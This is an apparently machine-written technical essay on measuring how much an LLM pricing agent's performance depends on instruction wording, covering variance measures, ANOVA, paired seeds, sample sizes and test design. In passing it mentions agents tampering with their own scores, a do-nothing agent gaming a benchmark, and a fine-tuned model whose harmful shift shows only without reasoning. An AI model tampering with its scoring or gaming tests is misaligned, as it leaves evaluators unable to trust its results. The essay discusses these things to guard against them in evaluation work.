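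The obedient agent's low score looks the same as a suggestible agent's, so telling them apart takes other tests. Rewording the neutral instruction without changing what it asks for would not change the obedient agent's results, but it might shift the suggestible agent's prices. If the goal itself were replaced, the obedient agent would pursue the new one accurately, while the suggestible agent might respond to a single striking word in it.

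### Measuring steerability alongside consistency

Researchers call how reliably someone can move a model's output in a requested direction its steerability. The constant-price agent has none, and real models fall short in less extreme ways. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025), people saw a headline that a model had written and had five attempts to prompt the model into producing it again without using any of its words. Results were poor for all five models tested. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering works less well as requests become more specific, though its tests covered only single replies, without tools.

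*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) splits steering errors into two parts. The researchers asked models to rewrite texts and gave each text a position in a space whose dimensions were reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The steering error is the distance ‖z* − ẑ‖ between the requested position z* and the rewritten text's position ẑ. Miscalibration is the part of this error along the requested direction, where the model went too far or not far enough. The rest is side effects, which are changes nobody requested. This split is useful for thinking about leans. In the shop, an owner who asks for more volume is requesting movement along one dimension, and the lost profit is a side effect.

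Side effects were common even in the larger models. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make it more formal too. Its steering error averaged 0.535 on requests that went against this association, such as harder to read but less formal, and 0.404 on requests that went along with it. The word "volume" may similarly lead a pricing agent to offer discounts, but nobody appears to have tested that.

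The same researchers also trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with different rewards. The results show what can happen when a developer optimizes for only half of good behaviour. Lower numbers are better.

| Training reward | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Making the requested change | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Avoiding side effects | 1.463 | 0.025 |
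| Both | 0.294 | 0.160 |

A model that returned every text untouched would score 1 for miscalibration and have no side effects. The original model returned the text untouched for 13.2% of the prompts, much as the constant-price agent keeps the same price whatever its instructions are. Rewarding only the absence of side effects nearly eliminated them, but it left the model worse at making the requested change than if it had returned the text untouched. A developer who selected pricing agents only for consistency across scenarios would risk the same outcome. Pres and colleagues list this danger among the objections to their own proposal to train models for consistency, and they regard when consistency becomes "harmful rigidity" as an open question.

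Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, combine both requirements in one definition. A model understands what users want if prompts with the same intent produce the same distribution of responses and prompts with different intents produce different ones. They tested five models on estimation questions in areas such as travel and personal finance, varying both the intent and the phrasing. Differences in intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in the answers of the two smallest models, and for around 50% in the larger ones. The small models still looked better on a narrower measure, which compares the effect of intent only with the effect of phrasing, because hardly anything in the prompt affected their answers, including phrasing.

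This definition requires an agent's responses to differ when the intent differs, but not to differ in the right direction. A pricing agent that raised its prices whenever the owner asked for more sales would satisfy it, so a tester also needs directional tests.

Models can ignore details that should not matter and still respond to instructions that should, at least in simple decisions. Fish and colleagues asked models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. Adding one of 36 names for the user had no significant effect on the choices of the six models they tested this way, and which model was choosing explained 97.9% of the variance. When the prompt stated the interest rate the user wanted applied, the 15 models tested chose accordingly at least 94% of the time. In the task with workers and pay, 15 of the 16 models scored at least 0.92 out of 1 once a single goal replaced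 the two conflicting ones. None of these tests included an instruction that favoured a poor way of reaching the goal.

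## How is scenario-dependence measured?

A tester can measure scenario-dependence by how much an agent's results vary across scenarios, how they compare with a reference result, or how much the agent's actions change. Any of these measures can mislead on its own, and none can separate the effect of wording from chance without repeated runs.

Akarlar defines cross-scenario consistency as "performance variance across neutral vs. biased conditions" but never calculates it. The "consistency" score in one of Akarlar's charts instead measures how steady weekly profit was within a single one-year run, by dividing its average by its standard deviation. The chart's separate "stability" score, the Sharpe ratio, has the same value.

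The table below applies the main measures to Akarlar's nine published profits.

| | LLM-only | LLM+Guardian | Chimera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, neutral | $1,340K | $1,690K | $1,890K |
| Profit, volume-biased | −$99K | $658K | $1,520K |
| Profit, margin-biased | $1,620K | $1,690K | $1,960K |
| Range | $1,719K | $1,032K | $440K |
| Standard deviation | $922K | $596K | $236K |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
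| Worst result ÷ neutral result | −0.07 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Capped ratio, biased ÷ neutral | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Average shortfall from $2,220K | $1,266K | $874K | $430K |

By every measure, Chimera is the most consistent agent and the LLM-only agent is the least, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. The LLM-only agent looks about three times as bad as Chimera by average shortfall and more than seven times as bad by the coefficient of variation.

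### Range, standard deviation and coefficient of variation

The range is the best scenario result minus the worst. For the LLM-only agent, the range is 1,620 − (−99) = 1,719 thousand dollars. It doesn't reflect the results in between or show whether the neutral result was near the top or the bottom.

The range also tends to grow with the number of scenarios, because an extra scenario can widen it but never narrow it. If wording has no effect and results are normally distributed across runs, the range will average 1.7 standard deviations for three scenarios with one run each, and 3.1 for ten. Ranges from tests with different numbers of scenarios are therefore not comparable.

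The standard deviation uses every scenario:

s = √[ Σ(x̄ₛ − x̄)² / (k − 1) ]

Here x̄ₛ is the average result in scenario s, x̄ is the average of those averages, and k is the number of scenarios. The LLM-only agent's three profits average $954K, and they are $386K above, $1,053K below and $666K above that average. Squaring these differences, adding them, dividing by two and taking the square root gives $922K. Akarlar's definition refers to the variance, s², which is hard to interpret because it is in squared dollars. Some software divides by k instead of k − 1, which would give $753K, $486K and $193K for the three systems, so a tester should state which version they used.

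The standard deviation rises with gains as well as losses, so the LLM-only agent would have looked more consistent if it had made less money. If it had earned only $1,340K under the margin-biased instruction, as it did under the neutral one, its standard deviation would have fallen from $922K to $831K.

The standard deviation also doesn't measure how good the results are. An agent that charged $50, the unit cost, every week and never advertised would lose the year's $156K overhead whatever its instructions were, so its range and standard deviation would both be zero.

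The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation by the mean, CV = s / x̄. It can be used to compare a small shop with a large one, but it is misleading when the mean is close to zero. Suppose Akarlar's shop paid overhead of $21,000 a week instead of $3,000 and the LLM-only agent set the same prices. Each year's profit would fall by $936K, so the mean would fall to about $18K and the coefficient would jump from 0.97 to 52. At $22,000 a week, the mean would be negative and the coefficient would be −27. The standard deviation would be $922K in all three cases, because the wording would have the same effect in dollars.

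Rabanser and colleagues apply the coefficient of variation to an agent's costs, running time and number of tool calls. The coefficient usually works for these measures because they are always positive. It is a poor choice for a shop's profit, which can be negative.

### Comparing results with a reference

The ratio of an agent's worst scenario result to its neutral result shows how much of its normal performance it keeps under the least favorable instruction. Chimera kept 80% of its neutral profit and LLM+Guardian kept 39%, while the LLM-only agent's ratio was slightly negative because it lost money in its worst scenario. Unlike the standard deviation, this ratio doesn't penalize an agent for doing better under some instructions.

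A weak neutral result makes the agent's ratio look better. If LLM+Guardian had earned $700K under the neutral instruction instead of $1,690K, its ratio would have risen from 0.39 to 0.94, even though none of its results had improved. The ratio is meaningless when the neutral result is a loss. The agent that always charges $50 gets a perfect ratio of −156 / −156 = 1 despite losing money.

Reporting both the drop from the baseline and the range is more informative than reporting either alone. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports both for models answering reworded benchmark questions. For Llama-3.1-70B, the drop from the original wording to the worst paraphrase averaged −0.01 percentage points, and the range averaged 2.37. On average, then, the worst paraphrase didn't lower the score, and the range came from paraphrases that raised it. For GPT-5, both figures were 5.66,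 so the whole range came from paraphrases that lowered the score.

**The capped paraphrase ratio.** Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording as

R = min(accuracy under paraphrase / baseline accuracy, 1).

An agent that solves 80% of tasks with the original instructions and 72% with paraphrased ones scores 0.9. The score is capped at 1, so it doesn't reflect gains. An agent whose accuracy rises from 80% to 95% scores 1, the same as an agent whose accuracy doesn't change, even though the first agent's accuracy depends on wording.

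Akarlar's biased instructions are not paraphrases, but the same formula can be applied to them. With the cap, all three systems score exactly 1 under the margin-biased instruction alone, which hides the LLM-only agent's 21% gain. The table instead averages each system's two biased results before dividing, so a gain under one instruction can offset a loss under the other. With paraphrases, an agent could fail ten tasks it used to solve, solve ten it used to fail, and still score 1.

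The cap also means that chance variation lowers the average score. Suppose an agent's true accuracy is the same under both wordings, but chance makes the measured ratio 0.95 in half of all tests and 1.05 in the other half. The cap turns 1.05 into 1, so the average score is 0.975 instead of 1, and the agent wrongly appears slightly sensitive to wording.

The **shortfall from the best known result** is Bₛ − x̄ₛ, where Bₛ is the best known result in scenario s. The best published profit in Akarlar's market is $2,220K, from a Chimera run under the neutral instruction with a low trust multiplier. The market was the same in every scenario and the biased instructions did not rule out the prices used in that run, so $2,220K is a fair benchmark for all three scenarios.

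| Shortfall | LLM-only | LLM+Guardian | Chimera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $880K | $530K | $330K |
| Volume-biased | $2,319K | $1,562K | $700K |
| Margin-biased | $600K | $530K | $260K |

Shortfall is the only measure here that shows how badly the agent that always charges $50 performs: it falls $2,376K short in every scenario. Under this measure, the LLM-only agent's margin-biased year also counts as an improvement. However, shortfall depends on the choice of benchmark. If the tester used the best result for each instruction instead, Chimera would set the benchmark in both biased scenarios and have no shortfall in either. And $2,220K is probably not the highest possible profit, so a later run could raise the benchmark and increase every shortfall in the table, even if none of these agents changed.

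Shortfall also reflects both general skill and sensitivity to wording. LLM+Guardian fell short by $1,562K under the volume-biased instruction, but it also fell short by $530K under the neutral one. The other $1,032K appeared when the instruction changed.

### Separating wording from chance

None of the measures so far can distinguish an effect of wording from ordinary run-to-run variation. Repeating a single prompt doesn't separate the two either. In *When Stability Fails*, a 2026 study of models selecting genes from experimental data, some models returned very stable lists when the same prompt was repeated, but two similarly worded prompts could produce lists with little overlap.

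The simplest approach is to measure variation across random seeds separately from variation across wordings. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports one standard deviation across 10 random seeds with the same wording and another across 30 wordings at temperature zero. It treats the first as undefined if a model gives fewer than two valid answers, because a model that refuses to answer would otherwise appear perfectly stable. The standard deviation across seeds should also be treated as undefined for a shop agent that crashes in the first week of every run.

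With several runs per scenario, a tester can go further and subtract the chance part. Suppose each result is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the wording and an independent random error. Then, on average,

variance of observed scenario means = σ²(wording) + σ²(run) / n,

where n is the number of runs per scenario. Averaging n runs divides the random part by n, but it leaves the effect of wording untouched, since every run in a scenario has the same instruction.

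Suppose a tester words the neutral instruction in three ways and runs the shop agent four times with each. The average profits are $1,300K, $1,400K and $1,500K, and runs with the same wording have a standard deviation of $100K. In squared thousands of dollars:

1. The variance of the three averages is 10,000.
2. The run-to-run variance is 100² = 10,000, and dividing it by four runs gives 2,500.
3. The estimated wording variance is 10,000 − 2,500 = 7,500, a standard deviation of about $87K.

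Chance alone would be expected to produce a quarter of the variance between the averages. If the tester had run each wording only once and got the same three profits, subtracting the variance expected from chance would have left nothing. In a small test the result can even be negative, which means the tester can't distinguish any wording effect from chance.

Analysis of variance, or ANOVA, turns the same comparison into a ratio:

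F = n × (variance of scenario means) / (run-to-run variance)

If wording has no effect, the top and bottom of this fraction both estimate the run-to-run variance, so F should be near 1. Here F is 4 × 10,000 / 10,000 = 4. With three wordings and four runs of each, chance alone would produce an F of 4 or more about 6% of the time, so the evidence that wording matters is suggestive but not strong.

The standard calculation assumes that runs vary equally in every scenario, which is often false for agents. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, higher-scoring configurations varied less from run to run.

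Akarlar's nine single runs can't support this analysis by themselves. If the five neutral Chimera runs with different trust multipliers are treated as rough repeats, the run-to-run standard deviation is about $90K. The variance is then about 8,100 between runs and 55,900 between Chimera's three scenarios, which gives an F of 6.9. With so little data, chance would produce an F that high about 5% of the time, so Chimera's remaining dependence on its instruction is probable but not certain. For the LLM-only agent, the run-to-run standard deviation would have to be about $350K before chance became an equally plausible explanation.

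### The share of variance due to wording

Once a tester has both variances, the share due to wording is

share = σ²(wording) / [σ²(wording) + σ²(run)].

If the tester in the example picked a wording at random and ran the agent once, 7,500 / 17,500, or 43%, of the variance in profit would come from the wording and the other 57% from chance. Statisticians call the wording's share the intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses it to separate differences between tasks from an agent's inconsistency on the same task.

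Whether a high share is good depends on what is being compared. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* compared agent configurations and found that configuration accounted for 46.1% of the variance in scores among runs that made a genuine attempt at the task. A higher share is useful there because a single run gives more information about which configuration is better. When prompts differ only by harmless rewording, testers want the share to be close to zero.

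A few disastrous runs can distort the calculation because it squares every deviation. On one astronomy task in the same study, only 4.7% of completed runs failed to score clearly above random guessing, but leaving them out reduced the share of variance due to configuration from 29.4% to 6.9%. A tester whose agent runs a shop can report how often the agent lost money and analyse the variance with and without the loss-making runs. Both figures are needed because leaving runs out based on their results can also bias the analysis.

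The share also depends on what else varies. Romanou and colleagues divided the variance in correct answers between the difficulty of the questions and the wording. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. But the commercial models had less total variance, so a given share represented a smaller effect. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers ran each wording once and any run-to-run variation counted as an effect of wording.

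The measured effect of a prompt also depends on the outcome chosen. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt explained 4.22% of the variance in how many ideas a model produced, while the choice of model explained 51.25% and repeated sampling from the same model explained 33.70%. The prompt had much more influence on the quality of the ideas than on their number.

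**Several systems at once.** Generalizability theory extends this analysis to tests that vary more than one thing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that grade written responses, and distinguishes effects that raise or lower all scores together from effects that change their order. This distinction is useful for comparing agents, because a new wording that costs every agent $200K doesn't change which agent is best, but one that costs one agent $1 million and another nothing may.

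Akarlar's nine profits can be divided in this way:

| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Instruction | 57% |
| System | 29% |
| Instruction and system combined, plus chance | 13% |

The instruction accounts for about twice as much of the variation as the system does, which fits poorly with Akarlar's conclusion that architecture matters more than prompts. The last row includes differences in how much a biased instruction hurt each system, so any protection from Chimera's components would appear there. With one run per combination, nobody can separate that protection from chance. The percentages also depend heavily on which instructions Akarlar chose. A milder volume-biased instruction would probably have made the first figure much smaller.

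There is reason to treat rewordings and biased instructions differently. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts variance across prompt variants as measurement error only if the variants keep the task, answer format and scoring the same. Rewordings of the neutral instruction can meet that condition, and a variance describes them well because they are a sample of the many ways a manager might have phrased the same request. The volume-biased and margin-biased instructions are two specific choices that lean in opposite directions. Pooling them into one variance hides the effect of each, so it is clearer to report how far each result is from the neutral one. The volume-biased and margin-biased differences are, respectively, −$1,439K and +$280K for the LLM-only agent, −$1,032K and $0 for LLM+Guardian, and −$370K and +$70K for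 Chimera.

### Measuring actions instead of profit

Two agents can earn nearly the same profit in different ways. On the demand curve calculated earlier for Akarlar's shop, with trust, advertising and season held fixed, an agent that charges $110 every week makes about $42,800 a week before overhead and advertising. An agent that alternates weekly between $100 and $125 averages about $42,950. Over a year their profits differ by less than 1%, but the second agent's customers see the price rise by 25% every other week. If a single agent priced the first way under a neutral instruction and the second way under a biased one, it would appear consistent on every measure based on profit.

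Something like this may have happened in the experiment. LLM+Guardian earned $1.69 million under both the neutral and the margin-biased instructions, but its final trust was 0.68 under one and 0.63 under the other.

The distance between two price paths is the average weekly gap between them:

D = (1/52) × Σ |pₜ − qₜ|

Here pₜ and qₜ are the two prices in week t. For the steady and alternating agents, the gap is $10 in one week and $15 in the next, so D is $12.50. This measure is in dollars and easy to explain, but it is sensitive to timing. If two runs hold the same one-week sale, one in week 20 and the other in week 21, D counts a difference in both weeks.

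For actions that fall into categories, a tester can compare how often the agent takes each one. The Jensen-Shannon divergence does this by measuring how far two sets of frequencies, P and Q, lie from their average M:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The measure is 0 when the action frequencies are identical and 1 when the two runs have no actions in common. Suppose the agent behaves as follows under two instructions.

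| Weekly action | Neutral | Volume-biased | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the price | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Keep the price | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Cut the price | 20% | 60% | 40% |

The two halves of the formula contribute 0.066 and 0.058, which add up to a divergence of about 0.12. That looks small for an agent that cuts its price three times as often, so the raw frequencies should appear beside the divergence.

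The divergence ignores the order and size of actions. An agent that alternates 26 price rises with 26 price cuts has the same frequencies as one that raises its price for half the year and cuts it for the other half. The divergence between them is 0, although their price paths are very different. Rabanser and colleagues therefore add an edit distance, which counts how many actions you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. They divide this count by the length of the longer sequence.

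The two measures can give very different results. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a problem description through an issue-tracking tool instead of directly. An agent using the model Kimi-K2 scored 0.931 out of 1 for consistency of action frequencies but only 0.549 for consistency of order. It used mostly the same tools in a different order, and its accuracy fell to 25%. High consistency also didn't guarantee accuracy. On a data-processing benchmark, an agent using GPT-5-mini scored 0.96 to 0.98 for action frequencies while getting most tasks wrong.

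An agent's actions also vary between runs of the same scenario, so a difference between scenarios is hard to interpret without knowing how large that variation is. Raj and colleagues account for it with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. In its squared form, it adds the average similarity between runs within each of the two scenarios and subtracts twice the average similarity between runs from different scenarios. If the change of scenario has no effect, runs from different scenarios are as alike as runs from the same one, and the result is about zero. The same comparison works with price paths. If paths under the neutral and volume-biased instructions are $30 apart on average, while repeated runs of either instruction are $28 apart, changing the instruction has had very little effect on the paths.

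### A minimum set to report

A small set of figures covers the main weaknesses of the individual measures:

- **Results by scenario:** the average profit, the number of runs, the run-to-run standard deviation and the proportion of runs that lost money.
- **Effect of each biased instruction:** the difference from the neutral average, with its sign and a margin of error.
- **Quality of the results:** the worst scenario average in dollars, and the average shortfall from one fixed benchmark.
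- **Effect of harmless rewording:** the standard deviation due to wording after subtracting chance, along with its share of the variance.
- **Change in actions:** the average distance between price paths from different scenarios, next to the average distance between repeated runs of the same scenario.

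## How should the test be designed so that wording explains the result?

A tester can attribute a difference in results to wording only if nothing else differed between the scenarios and chance is unlikely to have produced so large a difference. Akarlar's experiment met neither condition, because it gave Chimera a differently structured prompt and used a single seed.

Meeting both conditions would have taken little time. The protocol below uses 72 simulated years per system, with six wordings of each of the three instructions and four runs of each wording. The LLM-only agent took about 0.7 seconds per weekly decision and Chimera about 2.8, so the full test would take roughly 45 minutes and three hours, respectively.

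### Step 1: Fix the goal and the score

Before the first run, the tester writes down what the owner wants and how a year will be scored. For the shop, the score might be the year's profit, plus or minus $300,000 for each full point of trust gained or lost. A tester who chooses the scoring rule after seeing the results can choose one that makes a case like the LLM-only agent's margin-biased year count as either a success or a failure.

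The agent should not be able to tamper with its own score. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests agents on research problems, a separate agent scores the results with a standard program, never with code the tested agent wrote. Likewise, a shop agent that can run code should have no access to the simulator's files.

The tester also decides in advance the largest difference in profit to ignore, say $150K. Without that limit, "no significant difference" can just mean too few runs. Suppose the volume-biased wordings lower profit by $40K on average, with a standard error of $90K. The 95% confidence interval runs from a $216K decrease to a $136K increase, so a decrease well over $150K is still possible. With four times as many runs and the same average, the interval would shrink to between a $128K decrease and a $48K increase. Both ends would be within the limit, so the tester could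 call the agent consistent.

### Step 2: Write several wordings of each instruction

If a test uses only one volume-biased wording, nobody can tell whether the agent responded to the bias toward volume or to a particular phrase. Akarlar's volume-biased instruction called for "aggressive" expansion and the margin-biased one did not, so the word "aggressive" may have caused some of the discounting.

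Phrasings meant to be equivalent can produce very different results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded a text-labelling prompt while trying to keep its meaning. Replacing words with synonyms moved the results by 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance, but restructuring the clauses moved them by 8 to 28 points compared with the other phrasings.

One solution is to write several sentence frames and change only the lean within each frame. Here are three of the six:

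| Frame | Neutral | Volume-biased | Margin-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize this year's profit without losing customers' trust, … | using whatever pricing works best. | mainly by selling more units. | mainly by earning more on each unit. |
| The shop should make as much profit as it can this year and keep its customers' trust. To do this, … | set prices as you see fit. | put higher sales first. | put higher margins first. |
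| Keep customers' trust and earn all the profit you can this year. We suggest … | any approach you like. | going for volume. | going for margin. |

Each row states the same goal, including trust, which Akarlar's biased instructions left out. Any wording that favors volume or margin also stays in the same position in the prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to psychological research with language models, warns that early and late parts of a prompt may carry different weight.

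The same guide warns that a model may infer a different situation from a changed prompt, such as a young company whose investors will accept losses. Every version should therefore state the same facts: the unit cost, the overhead, the length of the test, and that new customers bring no later sales except through trust.

### Step 3: Have people check which wordings mean the same

The people who check the wordings shouldn't know what the tester expects to find. They can read pairs of wordings and say whether the same owner could have written either one and wanted the same thing. Six wordings of one instruction make 15 pairs, so the three instructions make 45. The tester should mix in a few pairs that clearly differ in meaning to catch careless readers. If most readers think a wording differs in meaning from the others, the tester drops or rewrites it.

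Readers should also rate how strongly each biased prompt is worded in favor of volume or margin. If the volume-biased prompts are worded more strongly than the margin-biased ones, they may have a larger effect only because of the stronger language.

Hua and colleagues used a similar procedure to judge answers, but not prompts. They hired three students, didn't tell them the topic of the study, and settled disagreements by majority vote. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrased prompts, and one of these asked which answer the model "preferred", which is not quite the same as asking which is correct.

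Raj and colleagues also relied on machine paraphrases and assumed that these kept the original meaning. Some of their changes to coding tasks could include a time limit or a request to follow standard coding practices. An agent that works differently under a time limit may be following a new instruction rather than responding to the wording.

### Step 4: Give every system the same text

The LLM-only agent, the agent with a constraint checker and the full system should all receive the same instruction, word for word. Akarlar listed "prompt structure" among the architectural differences between the systems, but by that definition a better prompt counts as a better architecture, so the experiment can't compare the two.

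A system with extra components usually needs some extra text to explain them. The tester can avoid this by having the software call the checker and the predictor automatically and show the model the results. To measure how much a written procedure helps, the tester can run all four combinations:

| | No added components | Checker and predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | A | B |
| Instruction and written procedure | C | D |

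The procedure could follow Chimera's weekly steps, with the model making its own estimates in C. Comparing A with C then measures the effect of the extra wording, and comparing C with D measures the effect of the components. Akarlar compared the LLM-only agent with Chimera, which is roughly A against D.

Model settings, especially the amount of reasoning, need the same care. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice of which up to three-quarters was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour had clearly shifted. A pricing agent's sensitivity to wording could likewise vary greatly with the reasoning setting.

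Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the tester should alternate between the prompts instead of finishing all the runs with one before starting the next. Otherwise an update halfway through would look like an effect of wording. Each run should also start with no memory or files left over from earlier runs.

### Step 5: Add simple baselines and controls

Baselines show how much profit is available without a language model. One is a constant price, such as $110 every week. Another is a fixed rule that repeats last week's price change if profit rose and reverses it if profit fell. The tester should use practice runs to find the best constant price, so that it is a strong baseline. If that price earns $1.8 million a year, an agent that earns $1.5 million under every wording is consistent but not worth using.

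The test should also include an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran one on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. It passed 38% of them, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, because some requests were impossible and leaving the database unchanged counted as success. A do-nothing agent would also score misleadingly well in a shop that opened at $110, so the shop should open at a price that needs changing.

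The tester can add two more controls based on Kaplan's method. The first is to split the neutral runs into two batches and compare them. Both batches sample the same model under neutral wording, so they should show no difference. The second is to introduce a change of known size. Telling the agent to hold the price at $59 should cut the shop's profit by about as much as the demand formula predicts. If it doesn't, something in the setup is wrong.

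### Step 6: Share seeds across scenarios

A seed is the number that starts a simulator's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so the neutral and volume-biased runs can have the same good and bad weeks. Subtracting one result from the other for each seed then removes much of the effect of luck. The tester should repeat each scenario over many seeds, because a single seed produces only one version of the market.

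Setting the same seed isn't always enough to give two runs the same random draws. Suppose the simulator draws one random number per visitor to decide whether that visitor buys. If a lower price attracts 200 extra visitors in week 1, that run uses 200 extra numbers, and from week 2 its draws no longer line up with the other run's. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes this fault in disease simulations, where even a placebo vaccine can change who falls ill later if the program draws an extra number for each person vaccinated.

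Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "week 14, visitor 37". The number then stays the same whatever happened earlier. Using a separate sequence for each type of event is simpler but only partly solves the problem, because an extra event in one run can still change the numbers that later events of the same type receive.

The tester can check for the fault by running a scripted set of prices twice with the same seed, adding one unused random draw to the second run. If the profits differ, using the same seed isn't enough to keep random events matched between runs. Identical profits are reassuring but don't prove that every event is matched.

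### Step 7: Calculate how many runs are needed

For two scenarios with independent runs, the approximate number of runs in each is

n = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

Here the standard deviation is the run-to-run variation within a scenario, and the difference is the smallest one the tester wants to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

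Chimera earned $370K less under the volume-biased instruction than under the neutral one. The table shows how many runs per scenario it would take to detect a gap of that size. Both standard deviations in the table are assumptions. Chimera's five neutral runs with different trust multipliers suggested a standard deviation of only about $90K, but they all used the same simulated market, and other agents may vary more between runs.

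| Assumed standard deviation | Independent runs | Shared seeds, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $200K | 5 | 3 |
| $400K | 19 | 10 |

These figures are minimums. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends an exact calculation based on the t distribution when a group has fewer than about 30 members. That calculation raises the independent figures to 6 and 20 and the shared-seed figures to 5 and 12, so sharing seeds saves little in the smallest tests.

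The saving comes from the variance of the difference between two averages. If both scenarios have variance σ² and results with the same seed have correlation ρ, then

variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ) / n.

With ρ = 0.5, this is half of 2σ²/n, so half as many runs give the same precision. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula for two models answering the same questions. Its worked example reports a reduction of a third at this correlation, but that looks like an arithmetic slip, since the example's figures give a half.

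The correlation depends on how much of the variation comes from the market. If random market variation accounts for half of the variance between runs and affects both scenarios equally, the correlation is 0.5. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 in a simulated economy where the seed controlled all of the randomness. The correlation would probably be lower for a shop agent, because the simulator's seed doesn't control the language model's sampling. In Akarlar's shop, the gain from sharing seeds might be close to zero, since the published demand formula contains no random term. The correlation could also be negative, which would make shared seeds worse than independent ones.

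Halving the difference a test must detect quadruples the number of runs it needs. If the standard deviation is $200K, detecting the $70K gap between Chimera's neutral and margin-biased runs would take about 131 runs per scenario.

Testing many differences at once also requires a larger sample. Comparing two biased instructions with the neutral one for three systems takes six tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one could be about a quarter. Dividing the 5% by six keeps that overall chance to at most 5%, but raises the 16 in the formula to about 24.

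Akarlar's main claim, that Chimera is less sensitive to wording than the LLM-only agent, compares two differences. This doubles the variance, so the 16 becomes 32. But the published gap between the two systems' volume effects is $1,069K, which about five runs of each combination would detect even with a standard deviation of $400K. If giving both systems the same text shrank the gap to $370K, each combination would need 38 runs.

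Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise, unless the agent will run at that setting in practice. Suppose an agent cuts its price 55% of the time under one wording and 45% under another. At temperature zero it might always cut under the first and never under the second, so a slight effect of wording would look like a complete reversal.

### Step 8: Analyse whole years, not weeks

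A run of 52 weeks is one observation. The price and trust at the end of one week carry over into the next, and an early decision to discount can shape the whole year. Treating the weeks as 52 separate observations makes the result look much more certain than it is.

In the neutral scenario, the LLM-only agent's weekly profit had a standard deviation of $10,437. If the weeks were independent, the year's profit would vary between runs by about $10,437 × √52, or $75K. If the real run-to-run figure were $400K, the weekly calculation would understate the uncertainty by a factor of about five. The tester can't detect this from one run, however much weekly data it contains, because detecting it requires comparing the year's profit across runs.

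Question-and-answer tests have the same problem when several questions are about the same passage. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

Runs that share a wording aren't fully independent either. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats each separately started session as the experimental unit and includes the prompt as another source of random variation. A simpler method works for the shop. For each of the six frames, the tester subtracts the neutral profit from the volume-biased profit at each of four seeds and averages the four differences, which leaves six numbers to analyse. Each frame should have its own four seeds.

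Miller's sample-size formula, adapted to this design, shows what six frames can detect:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √[(ω² + 2σ²(1 − ρ) / K) / m]

Here m is the number of frames, K is the number of seeds per frame, and ω is how much the true effect of the lean varies between frames. If ω is $150K, σ is $400K and ρ is 0.5, a test with six frames and four seeds per frame could detect a difference of about $286K, or about $356K after allowing for the small number of frames. Both figures are below the $370K gap, so the test could detect it.

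Extra seeds reduce only the second term, so they can't make up for having few frames. Under the same assumptions, a test with 24 frames and one seed each would detect an effect of about $244K before any such allowance. If new wordings take little work to write and check, adding them is better than repeating old ones.

### Step 9: Keep some wordings unseen

Developers who repeatedly test an agent on the same six volume-biased wordings will tend to correct its behaviour only for those six. They might add a warning about the word "volume" and leave the agent just as easily swayed by "market share". The tester should therefore write extra wordings at the start, keep them from the developers and use them only in the final test. That test should also use new seeds that no predictor has trained on.

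The data held back for testing has to match the claim. Collodel (2026), in *Interpreting the Interpreter*, used simulated traders to predict how markets would react to European Central Bank press conferences. In one version, a second model rewrote the prompt to improve predictions on the earliest 75% of the conferences, and Collodel then checked the final prompt on the rest. This tests whether a prompt works for new events. To test whether an agent can handle new phrasing, the tester has to hold back some phrasings for the final check.

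### Could the scoring create the effect?

The September 2025 study by Hua and colleagues is the main evidence that rigid scoring exaggerates the effect of wording. It tested seven models on six benchmarks using 12 prompt templates, and the models always chose the most probable next token.

On multiple-choice tests, the rigid method scored a model by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options rather than by what it wrote. On questions about stories, it counted matching words, so "Fifty years" got only half marks when the expected answer was "50 years". The alternative was to give a language model the correct answer and have it judge whether the response meant the same.

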